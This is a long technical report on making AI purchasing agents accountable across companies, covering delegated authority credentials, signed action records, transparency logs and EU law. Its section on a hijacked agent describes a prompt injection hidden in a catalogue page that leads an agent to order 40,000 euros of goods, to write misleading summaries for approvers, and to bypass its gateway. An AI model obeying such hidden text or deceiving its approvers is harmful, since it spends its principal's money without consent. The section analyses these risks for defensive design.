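Replacing these algorithms is urgent for encryption because, as Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* points out, an attacker can store messages today and decrypt them later. Replacing them also matters for signatures. Although nobody can use a future computer to place an order today, someone could use one in 2035 to forge an order dated 2026, and A could cite that possibility to deny a genuine order.

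If attackers learn to compute private keys from public ones, A can still recover its KERI identifier with a special rotation, because the log contains the next keys only as hashes. The rotation reveals the old next keys, gives them a weight of 0 so that they can approve this one event but sign nothing else, and adds new signing keys that use a post-quantum algorithm, designed to resist quantum computers. An attacker first sees the old next keys when A publishes the rotation, and by then the witnesses should have stored it. This protects A's identifier as long as the hash function remains secure. It doesn't protect B's evidence, because the agent signed the order with a current key, whose public half was already in the log.

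New algorithms can fail too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature method that NIST was considering and that had survived two years of expert review. The attack reduced the work of finding a private key for HAWK's smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026). HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the method.

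A can reduce the risk by having its agent sign each order with two keys that use unrelated algorithms, so that a forger has to break both algorithms. In KERI, A could list both keys in the log and require both signatures. Public CAs can't yet certify a post-quantum key for a website, because the CA/Browser Forum's rules allow only RSA and ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method. A private CA can choose its own algorithms.

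B can also keep old evidence usable without A's help. It packages the order, the signature, the certificates or key log, and the first timestamp, then gets a new timestamp for the package from a service that uses a stronger algorithm. Suppose B does this in 2029 and the original algorithm fails in 2031. A forger can then create an order dated 2026, but he can't get a 2029 timestamp for it. B has to repeat the step before each algorithm fails. Whoever finds a weakness can keep it secret for months, so B should renew its timestamps on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for an announcement.

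## From a proven key to a record of what the agent did

A certificate, a KERI log or a blockchain entry can show that Company A controlled a certain key at 14:20. None of them contains the order for 40,000 euros unless A puts it there. If the agent signed the order, supplier B can prove that it was signed with A's key. An arbitrator may still ask whether anyone had allowed the agent to spend that much, what else the agent did that afternoon, and whether A has removed anything from its records. B therefore needs evidence of the agent's authority and a record of its actions that A cannot rewrite without being detected.

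### Authority that can only narrow

Suppose A's head of purchasing lets the buying agent spend money, and the agent passes some of the work to a subagent:

| Who | Limit per order | Suppliers | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of purchasing | 100,000 euros | All approved suppliers | December 31 |
| Buying agent | 50,000 euros | B, C and D | December 18 |
| Subagent | 10,000 euros | B | Today at 18:00 |

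Let *Lᵢ* be the limit per order at step *i*, *Sᵢ* the set of suppliers and *Tᵢ* the end date. Authority narrows if *Lᵢ₊₁* ≤ *Lᵢ*, *Sᵢ₊₁* ⊆ *Sᵢ* and *Tᵢ₊₁* ≤ *Tᵢ* at every step. B should accept an order for 40,000 euros from the buying agent and reject the same order from the subagent. Reece argues that B must be able to check every step using what the agent presents, without contacting A at that moment.

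This rule doesn't cap the total. A buying agent with 100,000 euros a month could give three subagents 50,000 each. Each subagent's limit is lower than the buying agent's, but together they could spend 150,000. As with the forty agents' joint budget, A needs a shared counter.

Limits on the agent also don't cover the employee who gave it the task. If someone in marketing asks the agent for laboratory equipment, the agent may be allowed to buy it even though the employee is not. Reece wants B to be able to check both the agent's permissions and the employee's.

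A can also require a person to approve any order above, say, 25,000 euros. In Reece's requirements, a subagent inherits this condition and can tighten it but not drop it. Each approval must cover one exact order and can be used only once.

### Token exchange and chained credentials

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes an OAuth extension for passing authority on. The subagent sends A's authorization server a token identifying the party it acts for and, optionally, one identifying itself. The server checks them and returns a new token for use at B.

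The new token can take two forms. An impersonation token names only the head of purchasing, so B cannot tell that an agent was involved. A delegation token also names the subagent. B needs a delegation token to attribute the order, but A's server decides which form to issue.

The exchange doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one. If A revokes the buying agent's token, the subagent's token may keep working until it expires, unless A's system passes the revocation on.

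A token can also list earlier actors, such as the buying agent. But the standard doesn't define how to build or check that list over several exchanges, according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). An earlier version of this draft calls the earlier actors ["informational only"]. The draft proposes that each actor sign a proof of its own step and that the server add the proof to a running hash. An auditor could then verify that the buying agent took part, but not that the order was within the agent's limits, because the draft leaves business rules to each company.

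KERI's companion format, ACDC, puts the limits and the chain into the credentials (Trust over IP, *Authentic Chained Data Containers (ACDC)*, 2026). The head of purchasing signs a credential for the buying agent's identifier that states the 50,000-euro limit. The buying agent then signs a credential for the subagent that contains the hash of the buying agent's own credential. B follows the hashes back to A's company credential. At each step, B checks that the holder of the earlier credential issued the later one, and that nobody has revoked either.

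B's software still has to compare the limits. A signature on a credential for 60,000 euros is valid even if the signer was allowed to spend only 50,000, so A and B need to agree on what each field means and how to tell whether it has narrowed.

W3C verifiable credentials can state the same limits. An issuer can include a reference to another credential, but the standard has no general rule for what authority passes through that reference. Companies have to agree on one separately.

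| | OAuth token exchange | ACDC | W3C verifiable credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the subagent's authority | A's authorization server | The buying agent | Whichever issuer the companies accept |
| How B checks earlier steps | Relies on the server | Verifies each credential | Depends on a separate agreement |
| Who makes sure limits narrow | The server | B's software | B's software |
| If A revokes the buying agent's authority | The subagent's token may survive | The chain fails when B checks for revocation | Depends on a separate agreement |

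Decentralized Identity Foundation material lists seven properties of sharing in the physical world, including that people can pass on part of a permission, revoke it later and name someone responsible for each step. ACDC comes closest to offering all three between companies. OAuth is much more common, though, and trusting the authorization server is usually enough for an agent that works only inside A.

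### vLEIs for agents

GLEIF's discussion paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (September 2026) proposes adding an Agent Mandate Credential below the role credentials that a company's officers hold. An officer would sign this credential for the agent's identifier. It would state what kinds of action the agent may take, up to what amount, with whom and until when.

In GLEIF's example, a chief financial officer authorizes a treasury agent to exchange currencies up to a set limit. The agent sends its payment instruction and the whole chain of credentials to a payment company. The company verifies the chain, checks that no credential has been revoked, and compares the instruction with the limit before it pays.

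The agent's identifier would be delegated under the officer's own key event log. This links the agent to a person but could be awkward when that person leaves, because A cannot change the delegator without creating a new identifier for the agent. Delegating from the company's main identifier and naming the officer only in the credential would avoid this.

According to GLEIF, verifying a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond if B's software already has the issuers' key histories, and several seconds if it has to fetch them all. Stored histories may not include a recent revocation, however. For a 40,000-euro order, B can easily wait the few seconds it takes to fetch everything again.

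For small payments between agents, GLEIF expects the cost of verification to approach or exceed the payment. This seems too pessimistic for most such payments today. The paper puts the average payment through x402, a protocol for payments between programs, at about 39 cents on the Base blockchain. If a server costs a dollar an hour, even five seconds of its time costs only about 0.14 cents. The delay is probably a bigger problem than the cost.

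Most of this has been proposed but not built. GLEIF hasn't defined the new credential's exact fields or the interface that payment companies would use, and it hasn't decided whether an agent may pass its mandate to a subagent. Its two pilots, for supplier payments and data purchases, are concepts, and the supplier pilot leaves out chains of several agents.

Agent-Anchor, a prototype from a team called YourData, gives a company's agents vLEI identities so that a customer can check, during a call or chat, whether an agent really comes from that company. Kech (2026), in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, reports that it was a runner-up in one category of GLEIF's hackathon in December 2025. The check would help against an impostor, but Kech doesn't describe the prototype as testing spending limits or recording what the agent did.

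Hood's independent draft, *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (2026), goes into more detail than GLEIF's paper. It proposes a chain from the company through an officer's role to a credential that names one agent and its limits. Hood treats an LEI alone as weaker evidence than the full chain. If an agent's identity document just contains A's LEI, B learns that the document's issuer recorded A as the owner and that A exists. With the full chain, B also learns which person authorized the agent and in what role. The draft is meant for Hood's own agent protocol, and he is still asking GLEIF for comments.

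### One signed record, field by field

Authority determines what the agent may do, and A can use the Acta format to record what it tried to do. Farley (2026) describes the format in an Internet-Draft, *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, and calls each record a receipt. These receipts are unrelated to KERI's witness receipts.

The format is mainly for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to call outside tools. A gateway, which is a separate program between the agent and its tools, checks each call against A's rules and signs the result. For the disputed order, the record could look like this:

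| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| type | protectmcp:decision | Identifies this as the result of a policy check |
| issued_at | The date and 14:20 | Time on the signer's clock |
| issuer_id | sb:issuer:4Kpm7Q3wXx2b | Identifies the signing key |
| tool_name | place_order | The tool the agent wanted to use |
| decision | allow | Could also be deny, rate_limit or require_approval |
| agent_tier, required_tier | signed-known for both | How far the gateway trusted the agent, and how much trust the tool requires |
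| policy_digest | sha256:a8f3…c91e | Hash of the rules in force |
| session_id | ses_7f8a2b | Groups calls from one session |
| payload_digest | Hash and size of the order | Connects the record to the order's text |
| action_ref | Hash of the agent's ID, type of action, required permissions and time | Lets another system refer to the same action |
| previousReceiptHash | Hash of the previous record | Links the records into a chain |
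| signature | Algorithm, key identifier and signature | Protects all the fields above |

The record doesn't contain the price, because Farley forbids including the details of a tool call. B has to keep the order and show that its hash matches payload_digest. That field is optional, and without it the record would fit any order the agent placed around that time.

The agent's name is missing too. An ID goes into action_ref, but only as part of a hash, so B has to know all the inputs to check it. A separate type of Acta record, for spending, includes the amount and currency but deliberately leaves out the company, the agent and the chain of authority to protect the buyer's privacy. That makes it a poor fit for a dispute about who bought something.

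B can use policy_digest to find out which rules the gateway applied. The gateway's software hashes each rule file, lists the names and hashes in a fixed order, and hashes the list. If A publishes the files, B can repeat the calculation. If A keeps them private, it can still reveal them to an arbitrator later, and the hash prevents it from substituting stricter rules.

Farley also defines an optional field for evidence behind the decision, such as a supplier check by an outside firm. The gateway fills in this field, so B should give the evidence extra weight only if the outside firm signed it and B can verify the signature with a key obtained elsewhere. Even then, the signature doesn't tie the evidence to this order, so A could attach the same supplier check to other orders.

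The record shows that the gateway allowed the call, but not that the order went through. The connection may have failed afterwards, or B's server may have refused the call. Farley expects a second record after the tool responds, but none of the draft's six record types is specifically for this. A better solution is for B to sign an acknowledgement that includes the order's hash and send it to A, so that each company holds the other's signature.

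B must not take the signing key from the record itself, because a forger could include his own. Farley suggests getting it from A's website, a DID document or a copy B saved earlier. A's website normally lists current keys, with dates that A can edit, whereas a KERI log or a did:ethr entry also has the key from March.

Acta is one developer's proposal, but it has working software. Farley's company, ScopeBlind, offers a gateway and a separate verification program, and Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents can read the records.

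### Transparency services

A can still rewrite a chain of records that only A has seen. The IETF's SCITT working group (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) has designed a general service to prevent this. A signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its admission rules, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed proof of inclusion. A passes the statement and the proof to B, who can verify both without contacting the service.

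This works much like Certificate Transparency, but the statement can be about anything. SCITT began with software supply chains, where a statement might list the components of a program. A statement could also be an Acta record or a signed order. As with certificates, the service doesn't check whether the statement is true, but A can't later replace it unnoticed.

SCITT needs the same protection against split views as other logs, which is for outsiders to compare copies or countersign the log's state.

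Farley tried something similar in a proof of concept. He submitted Acta records to Sigstore's public log and received signed timestamps, which make it harder for A to backdate a record.

### A thousand tool calls a second

A busy agent can't put every action in a witnessed log. Suppose A's agents make 1,000 tool calls a second and A's log has seven witnesses. Each event takes up to 2 × 7 = 14 exchanges, so logging each call as a separate event would take up to 14,000 exchanges a second.

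A can instead collect the records for ten seconds, hash each one and combine the 10,000 hashes into a Merkle tree, the structure that Certificate Transparency logs use. A then puts only the root hash in its key event log.

| | An event for every call | One root every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Events per day | 86,400,000 | 8,640 |
| Witness exchanges per second | 14,000 | 1.4 on average |
| Witness exchanges per day | about 1.2 billion | 120,960 |
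| Hashes needed to prove one call | None | Up to 14 |

To prove that the order was in a batch, B needs the record and at most ⌈log₂ 10,000⌉ = 14 other hashes, or 448 bytes. It doesn't need to see the other 9,999 records, which may concern its competitors. Farley uses the same kind of tree on a smaller scale to let A reveal one field of a record and keep the rest private. He adds random data to each field before hashing, because otherwise someone could find a hidden price by trying every likely amount.

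The root is useless without the records. If each record takes one kilobyte, A has to store about 86 gigabytes a day. A might lose or delete the records, so B should ask for its record and the 14 hashes as soon as A has anchored the batch.

Until then, A can still change the batch. If a call comes at the start of the ten seconds, A has time to remove its record or invent another. A can give each large order its own event immediately and batch only the small ones.

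Even at 8,640 events a day, the log has more than three million entries after a year, and a new supplier has to check all of them to find out which keys A uses now. A should therefore anchor its batches in the log of a separate identifier, delegated from the main one. The main identifier's witnesses can then still require a login for every event.

### Where to anchor the batches

| | Cost of one root every ten seconds | Delay after the batch closes | What B can prove later |
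|---|---|---|---|
| A's key event log | 120,960 witness exchanges a day | Usually a second or so, if the witnesses respond | Which of A's keys were in force, and that the batch came before A's later events |
| Transparency log | 8,640 submissions a day, at the operator's price | Seconds for some logs, hours for others | That the batch existed at a time stated by the log's operator |
| Ethereum | About 475 dollars a day | Seconds to enter a block, 13 to 19 minutes to become final | That the batch existed when the block was made |

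The Ethereum figure assumes that storing a root costs as much as submitting a rating to the ERC-8004 registry, which cost 5.5 cents in the study by Xiong and colleagues. Under the same assumption, storing the roots on BNB Smart Chain or Base would cost less than 45 dollars a day.

A can save most of this by waiting longer between roots. Posting one root an hour on Ethereum would cost about $1.30 a day. Each tree would have 3.6 million records, but a proof would grow only from 14 hashes to 22. However, A could alter records for up to an hour before posting their root.

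The key event log is cheap, but it has no clock and gives B little assurance if A owns the witnesses. Ethereum is the hardest to rewrite, but posting frequent batches to it is slow and expensive.

Company A would probably do best to anchor a root in its key event log every ten seconds and put the hash of the latest log entry on a blockchain once an hour. If A later shows an auditor a different version of the log, B can prove which version existed first, to within an hour.

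### A hijacked agent with a valid key

In case 3, the agent reads a catalogue page at 14:18 and follows instructions hidden in it to order goods for 40,000 euros. The amount is below the agent's limit, B is on its list of suppliers, and the gateway signs a record with the decision "allow". A anchors the batch ten seconds later. Every check succeeds, and B has excellent evidence that A's agent placed the order under A's rules.

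None of this shows what A wanted. Reece leaves this problem out of the requirements because limits on authority don't stop an agent from misusing the authority it has. Narrow limits can still help. If A had let the agent spend at most 5,000 euros per order, the hidden instructions would have done much less damage.

A rule requiring a person to approve large orders would also have helped, if that person had noticed something was wrong. Reece warns that an approval is only as reliable as the information the approver saw. A hijacked agent could write a reassuring summary, so the approval screen should take the price, goods and address directly from the order.

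Records can help A defend itself if they cover what the agent read as well as what it did. The record for 14:18 could contain the hash of the catalogue page. A could then produce its saved copy, show that the hash matches and point to the hidden text. The records would also show that the agent read the page before placing the order.

This still doesn't prove that the hidden text caused the order. A could rerun the agent on the same page, but AI models don't always give the same answer, and the provider may have replaced the model since. It would be persuasive if the agent ordered the goods in 19 of 20 runs with the hidden text and in none without it.

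It is also hard to prove who planted the text. A received the page over an encrypted connection, which doesn't give outsiders proof of what B's server sent, so they can't rule out that A added the hidden text to its own copy. If B signed its catalogue, A could show that the instructions came from B and would have a much stronger argument against paying.

### Who holds the signing key

The hijacked agent did not need to steal a key. Whether it could have done so depends on where A keeps the key:

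| Where A keeps the key | What a hijacked agent can do |
|---|---|
| In the agent's own process | Possibly copy the key, and sign anything |
| In a separate gateway | Request signatures for calls that A's rules allow |
| In secure hardware that signs for the agent | Sign anything while it has access, but not copy the key |
| In secure hardware that signs only for the gateway | Request signatures for calls that A's rules allow |

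The gateway protects better than hardware alone because it checks the content of the agent's signing requests. GLEIF describes a version from the company Terminal 3 that treats the AI model as untrusted. The model plans the work, and a separate program in protected hardware holds the keys, applies the rules and records each action.

This protects A only if the agent has no other way to act. If the agent also has an employee's password for B's web shop, it can place an order there without going through the gateway. Reece points out that a valid chain of authority doesn't prove that the agent used that authority. A should remove other passwords from the agent's environment, and B could refuse agent orders that arrive through the web shop, if it can recognize them.

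When an outside company hosts the agent, that company may hold the keys, and an intruder or a court could get them from it. For business payments, GLEIF prefers that companies keep their own keys. It cites an option Anthropic announced in May 2026, in which the model stays on Anthropic's servers but the agent's tools run on the customer's. A could then run the gateway itself and use a model it doesn't host.

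### What hardware attestation adds

B cannot tell from a signature whether A's gateway applied any rules, but hardware attestation can provide some evidence. When the gateway starts, a protected chip computes a hash of the gateway's software. B sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash and the gateway's public key. B checks the signature with a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, then compares the hash with that of a gateway program B has examined.

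Kech (2026), in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, writes that a hardware key can prove that a particular agent is running on a particular device, but not that the agent represents a licensed importer in Rotterdam. The first part needs qualifying, because a hardware key alone proves only that the device signed something. To know which program was running, B also needs the software's hash, and even the hash doesn't cover the instructions the model has read since it started.

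The model may also run on a different company's servers, where A's chip cannot measure it. According to GLEIF, proving that a running agent still matches the configuration its company authorized is an unsolved problem. GLEIF says the cloud provider, an outside service or the company that runs the agent could vouch for the agent's environment. It regards the last option as the most realistic for now, but A would then be vouching for itself.

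Attestation also makes B depend on the chip's manufacturer, much as it would on a CA. Researchers with physical access to a machine have extracted secrets from protected chips, and a dishonest A has that access to its own machines. B is better protected if the gateway runs at a cloud provider that has no stake in the order.

### Altered records and missing ones

If A changes the price in an order after anchoring the batch, the hash no longer matches. Anyone with the root can prove the change, but they can't run this check on a missing record.

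Removing a record from the middle of an Acta chain breaks the link to the next one, but removing the last ten records leaves a valid chain. Farley considers this the omission most worth guarding against, since the record A would most like to hide is usually a recent one. To address this, A can sign the number of records and the hash of the last one, and place both where it cannot change them later, such as in each root it anchors.

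The count doesn't help if A never made the record. A's gateway could place an order without logging it, or the agent could go around the gateway. Both are much harder if the gateway is attested, writes a record before every call, and is the only program with the necessary keys. Without such a gateway, B has to rely on its own records.

B can then show that it holds a signed order with no match in A's batches. To settle whether a match exists, A might have to reveal all 10,000 records from those ten seconds, including its dealings with other suppliers. A can avoid this by sorting each batch by order number. If B asks about order 518, A reveals only orders 517 and 519 and proves that they are next to each other in the tree. Someone still has to check that A sorted the batch, which an auditor can do without showing B the contents.

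A simpler protection is for A to number its orders to each supplier and include the number in the signed text. If B receives orders 17 and 19, it can ask about 18 the same day. B should number its acknowledgements too, so A can notice if B leaves one out. This doesn't work for actions that involve no second company, such as a change to A's own customer database, where A may hold the only records. A separate IETF proposal called AUDIT deals with linking records across several companies.

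## How the three systems fit agent accountability proposals

Researchers, standards bodies and governments have made several other proposals for holding agents accountable. Most would give each agent its own identity and have someone record what it does. Apart from GLEIF's plan for vLEI credentials, the main proposals don't require KERI or a blockchain. They mostly build on OAuth tokens, which in turn rely on certificates.

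### Agent IDs and authenticated delegation

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, down to a single chat session. Chan and colleagues point out that after an incident an investigator may not know whom to investigate, and that nobody may know whom to contact to shut down a faulty system. The identifier would work like an airliner's, which picks out one particular aircraft and also leads to information about others of the same model.

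In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues separated an agent instance's ID from "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to a legal person. They also called for ways to certify how an agent behaves, report incidents and undo an agent's actions.

All three systems can give Company A's forty buying agents separate IDs. Certificates and delegated KERI identifiers also work for single sessions, but registering every session on a blockchain would be expensive. Identity binding takes the same work in every system, because someone has to check the company.

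Supplier B may also want to reach a person at A while the agent is still placing absurd orders. A DID document or an ERC-8004 registration file can list a contact address, though no system can ensure that anyone answers. A certificate usually has only a name.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) focus on authority. They extend OpenID Connect, the standard behind "log in with" buttons, and use three signed tokens. The first identifies the user (here, A's head of purchasing), the second describes the agent, and the third refers to the other two and states what the user allows the agent to do. B can then check who delegated the task, to which agent and within what limits.

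This answers a question that an ordinary certificate doesn't, but it still depends on certificate authorities (CAs). B normally downloads the login provider's public key from a website that a CA has vouched for. If the provider later replaces the key, B may struggle to prove which key was in force in March. The provider could solve this by recording its signing keys in a KERI log, without changing the tokens.

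### The OpenID Foundation's white paper

South was also lead editor of *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper published in October 2025 by the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. It concludes that existing standards work for simple cases, such as an agent that uses its own company's tools, but run into difficulties when agents work across companies, pass authority to other agents, or keep working long after the user has stopped watching.

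The white paper recommends that agents act under delegated authority that names both the user and the agent, instead of impersonating the user. It also warns that agents that operate a web browser like a person can bypass controls built for software interfaces. The OpenID Foundation has since continued this work with a group on threats to agents, which contributed the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026).

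The disputed order is one of the difficult cases because it crosses from A to B. Reece likewise writes that existing mechanisms assume a single trust domain (one set of administrators) and only a few steps of delegation. KERI's companion format, ACDC, handles longer chains of delegation, so it addresses the white paper's concern more directly than KERI's key logs do.

### NIST and the US intelligence agencies

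NIST wants companies to treat agents as identifiable entities instead of "anonymous automation running under shared credentials", in the words of Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The February 2026 concept paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

Fisher and Galluzzo drew on those responses in their August 27, 2026 NIST article, *Back to the Future*. They want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. They name OAuth, SPIFFE and X.509 certificates as starting points and WIMSE as an emerging addition. They don't mention KERI, decentralized identifiers or blockchains.

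The article describes several habits that would ruin B's evidence under any of the three systems. Employees give agents their own passwords, or run them on a laptop under their own user account, so the log shows that the employee placed the order. Fisher and Galluzzo also warn against asking people to approve too much. Attackers already send login requests until a tired user accepts one, and users get used to clicking "allow" when an agent keeps asking for permission. A signed approval proves that someone clicked, but if that person approved 200 requests the same day, an arbitrator may doubt that they read this one.

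In a comment below the article, the company Hushmesh objected that an agent inherits the weaknesses of whoever runs it, including weaknesses in their staff and key management. B would have to trust these without being able to check them. Hushmesh proposes and is developing a new architecture in which cryptographic identifiers link agents to people, organizations and permissions. The objection is fair, but new identifiers would only partly answer it. A KERI log records that A changed its keys, but not whether A keeps them on an unprotected server.

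NIST has not chosen a design for agents that operate across companies. It plans further articles, an online collection of resources and publications alongside its demonstration project, so its work so far is more advice on good practice than a set of requirements.

In August 2026, Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies, called for "a common identity system" that includes agents. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) compares such an identity to a digital birth certificate. Under the agencies' "zero trust" approach, people and devices get as little access as possible and must repeatedly prove who they are. Cossa said that agents had upset this model because they need broad access to work independently. The agencies had no unified identity system for agents, but he planned to begin pilots in the fall.

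A private CA suits this purpose well. The agencies can agree on whose root certificate to install, and they don't have to publish anything. A public blockchain would show outsiders when an agency added agents or changed their keys. But a birth certificate would not be enough, because it doesn't state what its holder may do or whether the credential has since been withdrawn. Cossa also wants detailed permissions for people, devices and agents.

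### AUDIT: linking the records of several parties

AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability) deals mainly with records. In the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz, the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part of an interaction. All the records contain the same trace identifier, so an auditor can put them together later. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types:

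- An interaction record contains what people and agents said to each other, such as the head of purchasing's request for laboratory equipment.
- A delegation record shows who passed authority to whom, and with what limits.
- An authorization transition record shows a change in permissions, such as an approval or a revocation.
- An action record describes what happened where a request took effect.

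An auditor investigating the 40,000-euro order would start with B's record of the request. The trace identifier leads to A's delegation records, and the authorization transitions show what the agent was allowed to spend at 14:20. If A revoked the agent's authority at 14:15, B's record will conflict with A's. B's record describes the request as B's server received it, so the auditor can check the agent's own account against it.

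Kühlewind and Birkholz let the parties strengthen a record with hardware attestation or an entry in a SCITT log, but require neither. They also let each agent store its own records and exchange copies with the agent at the other end, but acknowledge that this requires more trust in the agents' operators than an independent store would.

AUDIT identifies agents with WIMSE's short-lived credentials, which a private CA can provide. Its records are supposed to last much longer than the agent, so B must save the credential with them. KERI would preserve the history of A's keys, but AUDIT would still have to record what the agent did.

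The IETF has been slow to take this up. In May, Kühlewind (2026) asked for a session to prepare a working group in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, and expected about 100 people. The IETF declined the request on July 6. Flanagan confirms that a session took place in San Francisco in November. The IETF's agenda set aside half an hour for open discussion of the group's scope and charter, and ruled out presentations of particular solutions. Such a session helps the IETF's leadership decide whether to create a working group. The September architecture was still an individual draft that no working group had adopted.

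### KYA-OS and decentralized identifiers

KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) is a specification for agent identity and delegation, not an operating system. The identity-verification company Vouched donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026. It was then called MCP-I, and Vouched demonstrated delegation credentials and audit trails live in April, according to W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026).

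The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels. At level 1, companies use the login tokens they already have. Level 2 adds decentralized identifiers, credentials for delegated authority and support for revocation. Level 3 adds management of an agent's whole life cycle and "immutable auditing", and requires the software on both sides to support KYA-OS.

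B can't tell from a level how good the evidence is, because the history of A's keys could be on Ethereum (did:ethr) or on A's own website (did:webvh). B should therefore ask which method A uses and who could detect a change to the audit records.

CAs identify websites across organizations every day, and B can use the same method to check A's domain. The foundation's director, Grace Rachmany, therefore goes too far in saying that centralized identity solutions "break down" when agents work across organizations. Proof of authority is more likely to fail, since B cannot see inside A's authorization server. KYA-OS addresses this with signed credentials, which B can check without prior technical arrangements with A, though B still has to decide whose credentials to believe.

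### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Providers and the organizations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

The Act's high-risk list includes systems that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. An agent that buys laboratory equipment is not on it, so these duties would not normally cover the disputed order.

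The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied the duties to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as machinery, a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under the later dates, nobody has to keep these logs yet, so a company that uses an agent to screen applicants should check the amended text.

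Even when the duties apply, they will give B limited help. The Act doesn't require an operator to sign the logs, link their entries by hashes or give copies to an outsider, so a log file that A can edit could satisfy the logging rule. Six months is also short for a commercial dispute, since a supplier usually has years to sue. A separate duty requires telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, but a notice that "this is an AI agent" doesn't name its operator.

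### When a signature has special legal standing

The EU's eIDAS regulation gives some certificate-based signatures a legal advantage. Under its basic rule, a court may not reject a signature as evidence merely because it is electronic. This rule also protects signatures made with a KERI or Ethereum key, but B still has to convince the court that the key belonged to A.

A "qualified electronic seal" makes B's case easier. A seal is a company's counterpart to a person's signature, so it suits an agent that acts for a company. If an order has a qualified seal, courts presume that nobody has altered it and that it came from the company named in the certificate, unless A produces evidence to the contrary. This matters most in case 2, where A falsely reports that its key was stolen, because the report alone would probably not be enough to overturn the presumption.

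Few of the certificates that agents use today qualify. For a qualified seal, A has to get the certificate from a qualified trust service provider, which a national authority supervises, and create the seal with certified hardware. An ordinary website certificate doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does a SPIRE certificate from A's own CA. Even a qualified seal doesn't show that A's head of purchasing approved the order.

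Since 2024, eIDAS has covered electronic ledgers too. Courts presume that the records in a qualified ledger are intact and in the right order, but a ledger qualifies only if qualified trust service providers create and manage it. Ethereum's validators aren't qualified providers. A KERI log may well fit the general definition of a ledger, but it would need qualified providers to get this presumption.

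A and B can combine the systems. B can send the hash of a KERI-signed order to a qualified timestamping service, and courts will then presume that the time is accurate. A qualified provider could also certify a key that appears in A's KERI log, if the certified hardware supports that type of key. A would then have both the legal presumption and a continuous history of its keys.

EU countries recognize each other's qualified seals, but other countries don't have to give them the same legal effect. In the United States, the E-SIGN Act of 2000 allows "electronic agents" to form contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The Act doesn't favour CAs over the other two systems, so B has to prove attribution with whatever evidence it has.

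### The requirements side by side

The table compares what these proposals and laws ask for with what each system can supply.

| Requirement | Certificate authorities | KERI | Blockchains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named legal person | Yes, with a certificate that names a checked company; a domain certificate is not enough | Only with a vLEI or similar credential | Only with a credential from an issuer B trusts |
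| Proof of delegated authority | Needs OAuth tokens or credentials | The log can show that A approved the agent; spending limits need ACDC credentials | Needs credentials, or a smart contract that enforces the limits |
| Durable log | Public logs cover website certificates, not actions | Keeps the key history, and hashes of actions if A anchors them; B needs outside copies | Keeps registered keys and anchored hashes, for a fee |
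| Revocation within a stated time | Public CAs have 24 hours to revoke and up to 24 more to publish; a private CA can use one-hour certificates | No fixed time; often seconds if witnesses and watchers respond | Seconds to enter a block and 13 to 19 minutes to become final on Ethereum, if validators include it |
| Cross-border recognition | Software accepts public CAs almost everywhere; qualified seals have legal force across the EU | LEIs are international; no special legal standing | Readable everywhere; public blockchains have no special legal standing |
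| Privacy | A private CA need not publish anything; public website certificates appear in logs | A can use separate identifiers; anyone with a log can see its key changes | Changes are public and permanent |

CAs come closest to meeting the requirements for a named legal person and legal recognition. KERI works best when B has to prove an old key or check that A approved an agent. Blockchains provide the most durable shared record, but the proposals mostly call for records of actions, which would be expensive to post one at a time.

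Revocation is the least developed requirement. KYA-OS includes it from level 2, and AUDIT would record when it happened, but neither description gives a deadline by which B must stop accepting the agent. A and B can set one in their contract, for instance by requiring B to check A's key within the five minutes before it accepts any order above 10,000 euros. A public CA's revocation list would not be enough for such a check, because the list may be a day old.

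### Identifiers that reveal a person's activities

If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, the services it deals with can link their records of its activity. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline learns little from the flight search alone, but it can learn much more, such as the medical condition or the job interview, if the agent passes on its full instructions or the airline can link the search to the agent's other errands.

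The usual remedy is to give the agent a different identifier for each service, called a pairwise identifier. The agent could appear to the airline as one random string and to the clinic as another. If the airline and clinic compared their lists, they would find no match, but each could still recognize the agent when it returned.

The three systems support this to different degrees. A private CA can issue a separate certificate for each service. With KERI, the person can create separate identifiers for free, but if they all name the same delegator, each log leads back to it. A did:ethr identifier leaves no trace on the blockchain until its owner changes something. The change is then public, and if one account pays the fees for several identifiers, anyone can link them.

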